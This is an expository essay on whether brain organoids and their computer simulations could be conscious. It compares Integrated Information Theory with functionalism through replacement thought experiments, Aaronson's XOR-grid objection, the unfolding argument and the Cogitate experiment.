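Most entries in the table apply a general position to a case that its supporters have not discussed. The table also assumes that the program simulates the organoid faithfully. Some functionalists, including Kanai and Ma, would require the program to preserve the organoid's internal organization as well as its outputs.

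### Simulations as a substitute for cultures

Researchers may hope to avoid the moral questions about organoids by using simulations instead. If IIT is right, this would work, because it would replace a possibly conscious organoid with a program that is not conscious. Replacing the organoid with a closely matched neuromorphic chip would not avoid those questions.

If functionalism is right, a faithful simulation of a conscious organoid would also be conscious, so using the simulation instead would only transfer the risk to software. The risk might also grow. Chandaria and colleagues mention the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that conscious software could multiply suffering, because people could run many copies at high speed.

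A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a laboratory is undecided between IIT and functionalism, and that it thinks a certain kind of culture is equally likely to be conscious under either. It replaces each culture with n runs of a faithful simulation, each of which would count as a separate subject if functionalism were true. If p is the probability that the laboratory gives to functionalism, then

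expected number of subjects after the switch ÷ expected number before = p × n

If p is 10%, the switch lowers the expected number of subjects only if fewer than ten runs replace each culture. A study that tests many drug doses or connection strengths could easily need hundreds of runs. The number of subjects isn't all that matters, since a run may be short and a barely conscious system may be unable to suffer. But the calculation shows that even a small probability of functionalism can outweigh the benefit of switching when many runs replace each culture.

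Researchers can reduce this risk by making the simulation no more detailed than the question requires. The models of flat cultures described earlier, for example, do not copy the individual cells of a particular dish. A functionalist has less reason to worry about such a model than about one that reproduces every neuron, because the coarser model leaves out more of what the tissue computes. It may also be enough for many drug tests.

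## Does the theory make consciousness depend on irrelevant details of implementation?

Under IIT, an organoid and a perfect simulation of it could respond to every stimulus in the same way and still differ in experience. Many functionalists think the theory has therefore tied consciousness to something that doesn't matter. Their objection runs as follows:

1. The organoid and its simulation are functionally equivalent.
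2. They differ only in how they produce their states.
3. A difference of that kind cannot matter to experience.
4. So they have the same experience, or neither has any.
5. IIT says that the organoid could have an experience that the simulation lacks, so IIT is wrong about one of them.

The thought experiment assumes that the organoid and its simulation are functionally equivalent. But the objection is weak if the organoid's neurons form only tiny complexes, because IIT's conclusions about the two would then be nearly the same.

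Whether an organoid and its simulation differ "only" in how they produce their states depends on what counts as a detail. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that experience follows functional organization. His *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) defines a system's functional organization by its number of components, the states each can take, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input. A transition probability matrix records almost the same things, so Chalmers agrees with Tononi that causal organization matters and that chemistry matters only through it.

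Functionalism and IIT disagree about indirect dependence. In a conventional computer, simulated neurons affect one another only through a shared processor. A functionalist can accept that this indirect interaction preserves the organization of the original neurons. IIT does not accept this, because it requires that units have no parts in common. Kanai and Ma demand that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation name the causal structure it lacks, and IIT can be used to do this. The remaining dispute is whether the missing structure makes any difference to experience.

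### What could have happened

Part of the causal structure that matters in IIT can't be seen in a recording of activity, because it concerns what would have followed from other states. Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, finds this unacceptable. Suppose someone's colour-sensitive neurons are silent because the person is looking at a grey picture, because a lesion has destroyed the neurons, or because an experimenter has cooled them. Brette argues that under IIT, the person's present experience would depend on whether the cooling is reversible, and even on whether the cooling device might one day break down.

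Brette's objection goes too far, because IIT's probabilities concern the system's next step, not its distant future. A cooled neuron that can't fire now doesn't count, like the disabled units described earlier, whatever happens to the device later. Brette is right that under IIT, two brains with identical activity could differ in experience because of what their silent neurons could have done. But functionalists rely on unrealized possibilities too, since functional equivalence depends on how systems would respond to pulses that nobody ever sends.

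### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues that implementation cannot matter. Suppose a silicon copy of a person had the same functional organization but no experience. Engineers could build a series of intermediate cases by replacing the person's neurons one by one with chips. Each chip receives the signals its neuron received and sends the signals the neuron would have sent. When two neighbouring neurons have both been replaced, a direct digital link replaces the connection between them. The person behaves normally throughout.

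Experience must disappear somewhere along the series. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules in it, could switch a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers considers this very implausible because a law of nature would have to jump suddenly at an arbitrary point.

If experience faded instead, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have only faint experiences. Joe watches a basketball game and praises the bright red uniforms while experiencing a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. He is rational, attentive and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Some patients with brain damage insist they can see when they are blind, but they function abnormally, whereas Joe functions like everyone else. Chalmers concludes that experience most likely stays the same throughout.

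His second argument starts from the point that if experience disappears over the whole series, it must change noticeably within some stretch that replaces no more than a tenth of the brain. If surgeons installed the chips for that stretch beside the original neurons and let the person switch between the two, each switch would change the person's experience, perhaps from bright red to pink or back. But the functional organization would stay the same, so the person would never notice or report a change. Chalmers calls these "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). The argument also applies to a copy that has different experiences rather than none, such as blue where the original has red.

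Cerullo points out in *The Problem with Phi* (2015) that both arguments threaten IIT because it is not a form of computational functionalism. Chalmers offers them as arguments from plausibility, not as proof. An organoid presumably has no beliefs about its experience, so a half-replaced organoid could not be wrong about it in the way that Joe is. The arguments therefore apply to organoids only indirectly, because if human experience follows functional organization, the same law probably holds for other conscious systems.

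The chips in Chalmers's thought experiment also resemble the chip with one element per neuron more than they resemble a program, because they keep a separate physical part for each cell and a physical link for each connection. If each chip qualified as a unit and matched its neuron's probabilities, IIT would imply, as Chalmers concludes, that consciousness does not fade as chips replace neurons.

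Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London closed that gap in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*. In his version, tiny devices in the brain send each replaced neuron's input to an external computer, which calculates the output and sends it back. Once the computer has replaced two connected neurons, it also handles the connection between them. By the end, a conventional computer runs the whole brain, and the physical loops between neurons are gone.

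### Where Φ would fall

Shanahan takes IIT to imply that Φ would fall gradually, reaching almost zero when the last neuron is replaced. Under IIT 4.0, the result is more complicated. This analysis assumes that the neurons are the units, that their time step stays the same, and that the computer remains in the background.

A complex of n neurons contains 2ⁿ − 1 groups that could each specify a distinction, so every neuron that leaves the complex roughly halves that number. If ten neurons out of 100 move to the computer, the number of possible distinctions falls by a factor of about 1,000, although 90 neurons remain. The number of possible relations falls far more. The actual Φ depends on which distinctions exist, but in a richly connected complex most of it could disappear after only a few neurons have moved.

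This is awkward for IIT even without a computer, because the same arithmetic implies that someone who loses ten neurons keeps only a thousandth of their former consciousness, which nobody believes. A proponent could answer that the richness of experience depends on something like the logarithm of Φ, but that would be an addition to the theory.

Whether any large complex survives depends on the wiring. In a ring where each neuron copies the one before it, the first replacement leaves a one-way chain, and φs drops to zero at once. Suppose instead that the connections are random and each neuron receives input from k others on average. If a fraction f of the neurons moves to the computer, the average neuron still receives input from k × (1 − f) of the remaining cells. In a large random network, extensive loops survive only while this average is above 1, which means until

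f = 1 − 1/k

With ten inputs per neuron, the loops would last until the computer had taken over 90% of the cells, and with 1,000 inputs, until it had taken over 99.9%. A complex would break up by these points at the latest, and possibly earlier, because it needs more than loops.

A subject can break up suddenly, as Tononi and Koch predict would happen if the fibres between the brain's hemispheres were weakened. The φ of each set of neurons may change smoothly, but under exclusion, a larger set stops being a subject as soon as a smaller set within it has higher φ. Exclusion therefore produces the kind of jump that Chalmers argues cannot come from combining gradual dependencies.

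IIT therefore allows both outcomes that Chalmers considers implausible, with long periods of decline and sudden breaks between them. Some philosophers avoid the dilemma by arguing that it is vague when experience ends. IIT's proponents cannot argue this, because they hold that every experience is definite and that the highest φs determines exactly which units belong to it.

### Twin Tononi

Shanahan makes Tononi the patient and calls the result Twin Tononi. The twin doesn't know about the operation. He defends IIT, rejects functionalism and insists that he is conscious, because the original would. Then someone shows him a scan of his inactive neurons and explains that a computer produces everything he says.

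The twin could refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan thinks the twin would give up the objection, since Tononi and Koch describe their own consciousness as the one thing they are certain of. To keep their theory, the real Tononi and Koch would have to say the twin is sincere but wrong.

This leads to a problem about self-knowledge. When asked how they know that they are conscious, Tononi and the twin give the same answer for the same functional reasons. Shanahan argues that a claim to be conscious is legitimate only if consciousness helps to cause it. According to IIT, Tononi is conscious because his brain has a high Φ, but he didn't measure his Φ before making the claim. Shanahan can imagine a machine that, unlike people, calculates its own Φ and reports the result. Its digital copy would correctly report that it was not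 conscious.

IIT's proponents would dispute the causal claim. According to *Only what exists can cause*, a person's conscious reasons and decisions are what cause the person's actions. On this view, Tononi's experience causes his statement that he is conscious, while many separate events in transistors cause the twin's. The two statements would then differ in standing, as true and implanted memories do.

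The reply is consistent, but it doesn't help either of them find out which one he is. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, also accept that a good model could predict what happens next without working out what they think genuinely exists. Someone could therefore predict every word of Tononi's statement without knowing his Φ.

Shanahan admits that functionalism has the same difficulty, because people can't inspect their brain's functional organization either. He proposes that we stop treating "I am conscious" as a report that could be right or wrong, and compares the statement to a magician's "Ta da!" on stepping out of a box. He would decide whether to treat an unfamiliar system as conscious by studying and interacting with it rather than applying a theory in advance. That approach works better for a talking machine than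 for an organoid, because people can interact with an organoid in very few ways.

Shanahan also imagines that someone tortures the twin and then restores the original neurons, with their connections updated. The real Tononi would remember the torture and complain. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to repeat the procedure, but with the memory erased before the neurons are restored. If the twin feels nothing, Tononi has nothing to lose by accepting, but Shanahan expects even the most committed supporter of IIT to refuse.

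A refusal would show less than he suggests, because someone who is 90% sure that IIT is right still sees a 10% chance of being tortured, and $10,000 is poor compensation for that. The example does show that few people would bet heavily on what IIT implies about simulations, which matters for anyone deciding how to treat one.

### Being and doing

IIT's proponents reject the assumption that experience must follow function. Tononi and Boly summarize their view as "being is not doing" and predict that computers may soon do everything people do without experiencing anything. They see a function as something a system does over time, and an experience as a structure that exists at a given moment and is determined by the causal power of the system's units.

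If IIT is right, causal structure is not an irrelevant detail of implementation. The theory treats experience as more like a bridge's strength than a calculator's answer. Calculators built in different ways can all add 7 and 5 correctly, but whether a bridge can carry a lorry depends on how it is built. A computer model of the bridge can't carry the lorry, even if it gives the same figures for every load.

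Dreams lend the view some support. A dreaming person has vivid experiences but may look the same as someone in dreamless sleep. This is a good argument against identifying consciousness with behaviour. It has less force against a functionalist who also counts what happens inside the brain, since the brain does different things in dreaming and dreamless sleep.

Tononi and Boly go further than Tononi and Koch did in 2014, writing that IIT's postulates can already "prove" that present-day computers would not share our experience even if they were functionally equivalent to us. Such a proof assumes the postulates, which functionalists deny, so it cannot settle whether implementation matters. Functionalists beg the question in the same way when they claim that only function matters.

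Tononi and Boly also argue that a description of the brain's functions would give no one reason to suspect that experience accompanies them. But the same is true of a description of its causal structure. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he can imagine beings with a Φ a trillion times higher than ours and no experience at all. Experience may be identical to causal structure, but one cannot infer this from the formulas alone.

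### Why evolution might favour integration

If a less integrated system could do everything a brain does, it may seem puzzling that evolution produced conscious brains. Tononi and Koch answer that integrated networks suit animals that must cope with complex surroundings. They cite studies of "animats", simulated creatures with small networks for brains, which evolved over 60,000 generations to find their way through mazes. The better adapted the animats were, the higher their simulated integrated information.

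Albantakis and colleagues tested the idea with a different task in 2014. Their animats had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. As the animats adapted, their networks gained more distinctions and more integrated information. The increase depended on how demanding the task was, and especially on whether it required memory.

Evolution likely favored recurrent brains because animals have limited space and energy. A feed-forward network can match a recurrent one for a limited time, but it generally needs more units and connections because it cannot reuse its parts. Recurrent brains are integrated, and under IIT experience comes with integration, so this would explain why experience evolved even if it has no separate function. Tononi and Koch say the theory takes no position on whether it has one.

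The animat studies don't answer the functionalist's objection, because they show which networks evolve when components are scarce, not which ones have experiences. By IIT's own standard, the animats had no experience of the kind their networks' Φ would suggest, because they were programs on ordinary computers. Engineers have much looser limits on size and energy, so they may never face the same pressure towards integration when they design computers. An organoid's recurrent circuits may partly reflect the evolution of human genes, but the organoid itself has not been selected for useful behaviour.

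Because no particular function requires integration, critics have also questioned whether any experiment could support IIT. They call this the unfolding argument.

### Aaronson's grid

The replacement arguments concern systems that behave like people but have almost no Φ. In May 2014, Aaronson considered the opposite case, systems that do nothing intelligent but have an enormous Φ.

His first example takes n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at n points. Error-correcting codes for CDs and DVDs use similar mathematics. Every output depends on every input, so there is no cheap way to cut the system in two. Using an early definition of Φ, which considered only cuts into two parts, Aaronson calculated

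Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p

where p is the number of values that each variable can take. This is half of all the information the system holds. With n around 10¹⁴, he argued, Φ would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain. To get this result he had to replace half of the calculations with repeats of the other half, which by his own account halved the amount of integration that was intuitively taking place. In the original design all the cuts tied, so the definition gave no single answer. He took this as another sign that the measure was fragile.

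A DVD player would not be a counterexample to IIT, because the theory applies to the gates in its circuits, not to the formula they compute. Aaronson anticipated this objection and turned to physical networks in which each gate has only a few wires. To meet the objection that his systems were feed-forward, he also fed their outputs back in as inputs.

Tononi replied in an essay that Aaronson published with his own response. Tononi accepted that such networks would be conscious and added that a plain square grid of XOR gates would be too. A two-input XOR gate turns on if exactly one input is on. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson worked out how Φ would grow with the number of gates.

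| Wiring | Connections across the middle | Growth of Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Line | One | Stays about the same |
| Square grid | About √n | In proportion to √n |
| Expander, a sparse network with no narrow place to cut | In proportion to n | In proportion to n |

A grid of a million gates has 1,000 rows of 1,000, so a cut down the middle crosses only about 1,000 connections. A grid with 100 times as many gates has about ten times the Φ, and Φ has no upper limit as the grid grows.

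Tononi defended the result partly by describing the experience of looking at a blank wall. The experience has a great deal of structure even though it seems empty, because every point is to the left or right of others, above or below them, and near or far from them. He argued that something physical must account for all these relations, and that a grid's causal structure has the right form. The grid would therefore experience empty space, whether its gates were on or off.

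Aaronson objected that seeing a wall is different from being one. This is a little unfair to Tononi, whose point concerns the circuits in the viewer's brain. A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out that some brain areas that seem important for vision are organized roughly like grids. Aaronson's better reply is that a rope also looks structured, with each point to the left or right of others, yet by his calculation a line of gates would have almost no Φ. How structured something looks therefore cannot explain why the theory counts the grid as conscious but not the line.

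Another reader, Alexander Vlasov, combined the two halves of the dispute by asking whether a large grid could be highly conscious while a computer simulating the same grid was not. IIT implies that this is possible. A functionalist would find this doubly strange, since neither system does anything that would normally suggest a mind.

### The grid in version 4.0

Aaronson's growth rates still hold in version 4.0, but as upper limits on φs, which determines whether a system is a subject. In a square grid of n error-free gates, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, a one-way cut down the middle affects √n gates and loses at most 1 ibit for each. The cut severs (n/2)² of the n × (n − 1) possible connections, so by the same reasoning as for the two 50-unit blocks described earlier, φs is below 4√n ibits. For a line, the limit is 4 ibits, however long the line is. A particular grid may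 have a φs well below its limit.

Φ can be very large even without a wide grid. The ring of parity gates that Mayeux analysed also has no wide middle. Cutting a 100-gate ring into two halves in one direction affects only two gates, so its φs is below 8 ibits, but its Φ is above 10³⁴³ ibits. This part of Aaronson's objection has therefore become stronger.

It has become harder to show that a simple network would be more conscious than a person. In the version that Aaronson used, Φ could not exceed the amount of information in the system, so a simple network could surpass a human brain's Φ fairly easily. Version 4.0 adds up relations, and their possible number grows extremely fast with the size of the system. One hundred neurons could in principle have about 2 to the power of 10³⁰ of them. By Mayeux's formula, a ring would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ gates to guarantee a Φ above that number. Real neurons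 probably have far fewer relations than the maximum, but nobody knows how many fewer. In principle, a large enough ring would still have a higher Φ than any given brain.

The earlier requirement that the smallest units be partly indeterministic is unlikely to let IIT avoid the conclusion that rings and grids can be conscious. Taken strictly, it rules out the error-free networks in these calculations. But real gates always make some errors, and very small error rates should not remove the integration in a small network.

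Proponents can also soften the conclusion by arguing that the grid would have no thoughts or pains, only an experience of something like bare space. In a comment published in the journalist John Horgan's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, the philosopher Adam Pautz asks what it could mean for such a grid to have more consciousness than a person. If it means only that the grid's structure has more parts, the claim is less shocking, but then it is unclear why anyone should call Φ the quantity of consciousness.

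### How much rests on intuition

Aaronson openly relies on common sense. He thinks that a theory of consciousness must first get the clear cases right, by saying that people are conscious and that rocks and DVD players are not. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, people would conclude that the thermometer was wrong. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), Aaronson adds that there is no independent consciousness meter to check a theory against.

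Adam McKenty, another reader of the blog, found a weakness in the comparison. People can feel the heat of many objects, but each person observes consciousness directly in only one. Someone who had only felt the heat of an electric kettle might decide that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug. Intuitions about grids could be wrong for the same reason. Pautz (2018), in *What Is IIT?*, does not regard objections like Aaronson's as decisive. A supporter of the theory can accept the result that a critic sees as a refutation and treat it as a discovery.

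Tononi's use of common sense is open to challenge. He counts it as a success that IIT predicts little integration in the cerebellum, but dismisses the common-sense belief that grids are unconscious. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum doesn't have a separate consciousness that cannot speak. There is some reason to treat the cases differently, since people who lose their cerebellum can say whether their experience has changed, and nobody has comparable evidence about a grid. But these reports support only the claim that the cerebellum is not part of the speaker's consciousness. Concluding that it has little consciousness of its own takes a further assumption.

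Chalmers trusts intuition less than Aaronson does. He answers the objection that a nation of people imitating neurons could not be conscious by saying that it seems just as odd that 10¹¹ neurons can be. His own argument still depends on judging it implausible that a rational person could be systematically wrong about their experience. That judgement has a better basis than one about whether grids are conscious, because it concerns beings who think and talk as we do, and people's reports are the main evidence for any science of consciousness.

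The replacement argument is therefore a less serious objection to IIT's verdict on organoids than to its claim that a simulated person would experience almost nothing. An organoid has no reports or beliefs for a simulation to preserve, and few people have firm intuitions about a few million neurons in a dish.

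## Can any experiment support or refute the difference between the verdicts?

Experiments could show how parts affect one another within an organoid, and within a computer simulating it, and so help to establish whether IIT's verdicts on them really differ. Critics argue that no experiment could show whether IIT is right to distinguish them. Their best-known argument comes from *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019).

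### Unfolding a loop

An alarm could consist of a single on–off unit. A pulse turns the unit on, and a connection to itself then keeps it on. Its φs is above zero while it is on because its next state depends on its present one.

An engineer can build the same alarm without a loop. Each pulse enters a chain of units and moves one unit along at every step. An output unit turns on if a pulse has just arrived or is anywhere in the chain. With 999 units in the chain, this second alarm gives exactly the same output as the first for 1,000 steps, so someone who saw only the pulses and the output could not tell the alarms apart during that time. Influence runs only forward in the second alarm, so its φs is zero, as is the φs of every part of it.

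Unfolding means replacing a network's loops with a longer one-way network. Doerig and colleagues rely on proofs that recurrent and feed-forward networks can both approximate any input–output function as closely as one likes.

### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which they interpret with the help of people's reports.
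2. For every recurrent system, there are feed-forward systems with the same input–output behaviour, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input–output behaviour unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that a particular kind of internal activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

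Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or outside science. In their argument, the theory is false if its proponents accept that an unfolded copy of a conscious system could be conscious, and outside science if they deny it, because no experiment could support them.

In one example, surgeons replace the sound-processing part of a person's brain with a feed-forward implant. The implant turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing ones, so the rest of the brain receives its usual signals. The person behaves exactly as before, still says they enjoy the sound of rain, and passes every hearing test. Yet IIT implies that their experience of sound could have changed or disappeared. Doerig and colleagues also count electrodes and magnetic pulses as inputs, so stimulating the brain directly would not reveal the change.

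The argument also works in reverse. An engineer could insert a device with a high φ into a feed-forward network, then add circuits that undo its effect on the signal so that the outputs stay the same. With the right device, a system could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it experienced the smell of ham. Under the exclusion rule, the subject that smelled the ham would be a component inside the system, so IIT's proponents could deny that the report was about that subject's experience. But they would have no experiment to show that the component smelled anything.

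### Three ways to count coins

IIT's proponents accept the facts behind the argument. They use three coin-counting systems in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* to illustrate how systems that perform the same function can differ in experience.

Each system works like a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. The system has three on–off units whose eight joint states stand for the counts from 0 to 7. A coin moves it to the next state; otherwise it stays where it is. All three systems use 000 for zero, 100 for one and 010 for two, but their codes for the later counts differ, so their units have to affect one another in different ways to get from one count to the next.

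| System, after one coin | φs of all three units | Complexes | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 ibits | One, of three units | 21.01 ibits |
| Second | 2 ibits | One, of three units | 3.64 ibits |
| Third | 0 | Three smaller ones | Low in each |

In the third system, influence runs only one way, from one unit to the other two.

A driver inserting coins could not tell which of the three systems was in the box. The systems also go through matching sequences of internal states, so a recording of the count would look the same for all three. A technician who opened the box and switched the units on and off could soon work out the wiring and calculate Φ, but could not check whether a system with a Φ of 21.01 ibits has more experience than one with 3.64, or whether any of them has experience at all.

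### A dilemma for other theories

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem affects nearly every theory of consciousness. Testing such a theory takes a prediction and an inference. The theory predicts an experience from internal data, such as a brain scan, and the experimenter infers an experience from a report or other behaviour. If o is all the data from one trial, the theory fails when

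inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

which means that the inferred experience is not among those the theory predicts.

Suppose a theory predicts from a scan that someone sees a cat, and the person says "cat". We then substitute a system that gives the same report but has different internal workings, from which the theory predicts that it sees a dog. Because the reports are the same, we infer the same experience in both systems, so the theory must be wrong about at least one of them unless the inference is wrong. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data and reports can vary independently, such a substitution exists for every possible report. In that case, either every inference from a report is mistaken or the theory is already false.

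A theory can avoid this by making its predictions depend strictly on reports. But then no report can contradict it, and Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify. They say this arguably applies to global workspace theory.

Simulating an organoid is the same kind of substitution as replacing a brain with a universal computer. It differs from unfolding, which replaces a recurrent network with a feed-forward one. The computer running the simulation may contain many loops, so the argument about the organoid and its simulation does not depend on feed-forward networks.

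The proof's independence assumption is very strong, since it requires that any internal data could occur together with any report. This is plausible if every possible machine counts as a test case, but much less so for people, since someone whose brain is in deep sleep cannot describe a film. Kleiner and Hoel reply that even in human brains, internal data can probably vary without a change in report, especially when experimenters stimulate the brain. They do not show that the data can vary enough to reverse every prediction, so their theorem leaves room for useful tests in people.

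Two papers disagree about whether functionalist theories face the same dilemma. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) offers a proof that no such substitutions exist for a very broad class of these theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) takes the opposite view and considers replacing a program with the shortest one that computes the same function. It argues that if a theory's prediction changes, there is a mismatch, and if the prediction can never change, the details of the original program are irrelevant and the theory is trivial.

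IIT's proponents cannot point to an observation that shows the organoid and its simulation differ in experience, and a functionalist who thinks they have the same experience cannot point to one that shows this either. Both systems would produce the same data whichever view was right.

### Replies to the unfolding argument

Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) defended theories like IIT in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*. According to a blog post about their paper, SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they objected that the unfolding argument assumes a behaviourist or functionalist outlook. They would qualify its premises so that two systems with the same input–output behaviour are alike except, possibly, in their consciousness. They also thought it fair to use what scientists know about the inside of a human head when comparing a person with a sealed box.

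Larissa Albantakis, one of IIT's developers, replied in the same year that scientists should look for the best explanation of all the evidence. Studies of people suggest that recurrent processing matters for human consciousness, and no comparable evidence suggests that feed-forward processing is enough. We therefore have weaker grounds for attributing consciousness to a feed-forward robot that talks like a person than to a person.

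Both replies challenge the premise about internal activity. Scientists should not start by assuming that loops indicate consciousness, but experiments could lead them to believe it. For example, they could interrupt the loops in a volunteer's visual cortex with magnetic pulses and ask what the volunteer saw. This test is not circular, because the volunteer's answer could contradict the theory.

However, interrupting a loop also changes what the brain does. Testing whether the loop itself matters would require replacing it with a feed-forward circuit that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, as in the sound implant example, but the volunteer would then give the same answers as before. The feasible experiment, interrupting the loop, can show that people need their loops to see, but not whether they need the loops themselves or only the signals the loops send.

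Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) responded to these and other critics in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that science rests on measurements, and that experience is measurable only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. In their view, IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable, so the level and content of an experience have no effect on what anyone says about it. People's reports about their experience would then be untrustworthy, and because IIT's axioms depend on such reports, accepting the theory would mean giving up the basis for its axioms.

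IIT's proponents would answer, as in the case of Twin Tononi, that conscious reasons do cause actions. But that answer provides no way to check whether integrated information is what makes Tononi conscious.

### Systems that report nothing

The unfolding argument usually concerns people and machines that talk. A simulated person would say that it was conscious, and IIT's proponents would have to explain why that report should not count as evidence. Neither an organoid nor its simulation gives a report that anyone accepts as evidence of experience.

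An experimenter can record an organoid's responses to pulses, and perhaps estimate some of its causal structure, but has no agreed way to get from those responses to an experience, a step Kleiner and Hoel call inference. They note that data to which the inference procedure does not apply cannot falsify a theory. For the same reason, such data cannot confirm one. If IIT implied that one organoid was conscious and another was not, no observation of either would count for or against the theory.

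Suppose researchers eventually agreed that an organoid which learned to avoid a certain pattern of stimulation probably felt something unpleasant. A faithful simulation would learn to avoid it too. IIT's proponents would have to accept this learning as a sign of experience in the organoid but not in the computer. They could do so only by appealing to the difference in causal structure, but the sign was supposed to test whether that difference matters to experience.

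Connecting the systems to someone who can talk would not help test the difference between the verdicts. Suppose surgeons could join an organoid to a volunteer's brain and later replace the organoid with a computer running the simulation. If the computer sent the same signals at the same times, the volunteer would describe both situations in the same words. If the volunteer's words changed, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the simulation or its connections.

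Some experiments could test whether people have applied IIT correctly, but not whether integrated information is what matters for consciousness. An organoid might turn out to contain no large integrated group of neurons, or a commercial processor might contain a large integrated group of components that nobody expected. Either result could shrink or reverse the difference between IIT's verdicts.

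### Testing in people and extrapolating

IIT's proponents want to test the theory first in people, who can report their experiences, and then apply it to systems such as organoids and computers. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Φ should be high in waking and dreaming and low in dreamless sleep and anaesthesia. The part of the brain with the highest φs should also be the part that clinical evidence links to consciousness. To the extent that such predictions succeed, the theory would offer a plausible basis for conclusions about animals and machines.

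Scientists often extrapolate from cases they can test to cases they cannot. Astronomers apply laws tested on Earth to stars that nobody will visit, and Kleiner and Hoel acknowledge that inaccessible predictions are not unusual. Whether such extrapolation is safe depends on whether the tested cases separate the factors that matter in the untested one, and they do not for organoids and their digital simulations.

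| | The brain's functions continue | The brain's functions stop or largely change |
|---|---|---|
| High integration | People who are awake | No human case; a large grid of XOR gates might qualify |
| Low integration | No human case; a computer simulating a brain would qualify | People in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia |

Human evidence comes mostly from the top left and bottom right of the table. When people lose consciousness, their brains become less integrated and also stop performing many of their waking functions. The perturbational complexity index tracks this change well, but both explanations predict its success. The verdict on a simulated brain concerns the bottom left, where integration is low and the functions remain.

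Doerig and colleagues suggest that an awake brain has a high φ because integration saves space and energy, much as in the evolutionary account described earlier. On their view, consciousness depends on function, but φ could still be a good marker of it in people. This account and IIT make the same predictions about φ in waking and sleeping people, but opposite predictions about whether a simulation is conscious. A scientist who considered them equally likely at first should therefore still consider them equally likely, however many of the predictions about people succeed. The scientist could still prefer IIT because it seems simpler or explains more about what experience is like, but those reasons don't come from the experiments.

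Evidence from people applies more directly to organoids than to simulations, because organoids consist of human neurons, work on similar timescales and probably contain loops. If integrated information explained a great deal about consciousness in the cortex, it would be reasonable to take seriously the possibility that a highly integrated organoid is conscious, even if integration isn't the whole explanation. But an organoid lacks most of the functions of an awake brain, so a functionalist could accept all the human evidence and still doubt that the organoid is conscious.

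Kleiner and Hoel object to testing theories on humans alone, arguing that this treats the reports and behaviour of everything else as uninformative about consciousness. If a complex animal acted as if it were in pain while the theory predicted that it felt nothing, the theory's prediction would automatically stand. This is a fair criticism of a strict rule, but researchers could give behaviour more weight the more closely a creature resembles humans. An injured octopus's behaviour would then count as some evidence, while the behaviour of a program written to reproduce a recording would count for much less. A functionalist would ask why physical resemblance should set the weights.

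### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium ran the largest test of IIT in people so far. Its members included supporters of IIT, supporters of global workspace theory, and researchers committed to neither. The two theories' supporters agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025.

The study's 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, or electrodes already implanted in participants with epilepsy.

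| What IIT's supporters predicted | Result |
|---|---|
| Areas at the back of the brain carry information about what a person sees | Held; some frontal areas carried information too |
| Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the person sees the picture | Held in parts of the visual and temporal cortex |
| Areas at the back of the brain stay synchronized with one another for that whole time | Failed |

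The failed prediction is the one most central to IIT. The theory requires the units of a complex to affect one another throughout an experience, and its supporters had expected lasting synchrony to be a sign of this. Implanted electrodes cover only small parts of each patient's brain, so the researchers may have missed some synchrony. But IIT's supporters had accepted the test beforehand, and the result counts against their theory.

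Global workspace theory did no better. Its supporters had predicted a burst of activity in the frontal cortex when a picture disappeared, but the researchers generally did not find one. The frontal cortex also carried little information about some features that people saw, such as which way a face was turned.

Nobody calculated Φ in this study. The predictions came from combining the theory with assumptions about anatomy, so the study tested where and when IIT's supporters expect a complex in the human brain. Even if every prediction had been confirmed, it would have remained open whether the activity produces experience because of its causal structure or because of what it does. And since all the participants saw every picture clearly, the study mainly compared different conscious experiences and could show little about what makes a system conscious at all.

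### Silent and disabled neurons

A second collaboration, INTREPID, is testing a more distinctive prediction, one that sets IIT against theories on which perception consists of the brain's predictions about its input. IIT implies that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired, but not if it has been disabled. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* adds that if a whole part of the main complex stopped working, the person would not notice that anything was missing. Albantakis described this test as under way in 2025, and no result appears to have been published yet.

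Unlike the other human tests, a test of this prediction seems able to change the brain's causal structure without changing its activity. But any resulting change in experience would be hard to detect. Suppose certain cells in a volunteer's visual cortex would have stayed silent from the moment a picture appeared until the volunteer had described it. If experimenters disable only those cells, every other cell receives the same signals it would have received anyway. The volunteer should therefore give the same description, even if IIT is right that the experience has changed.

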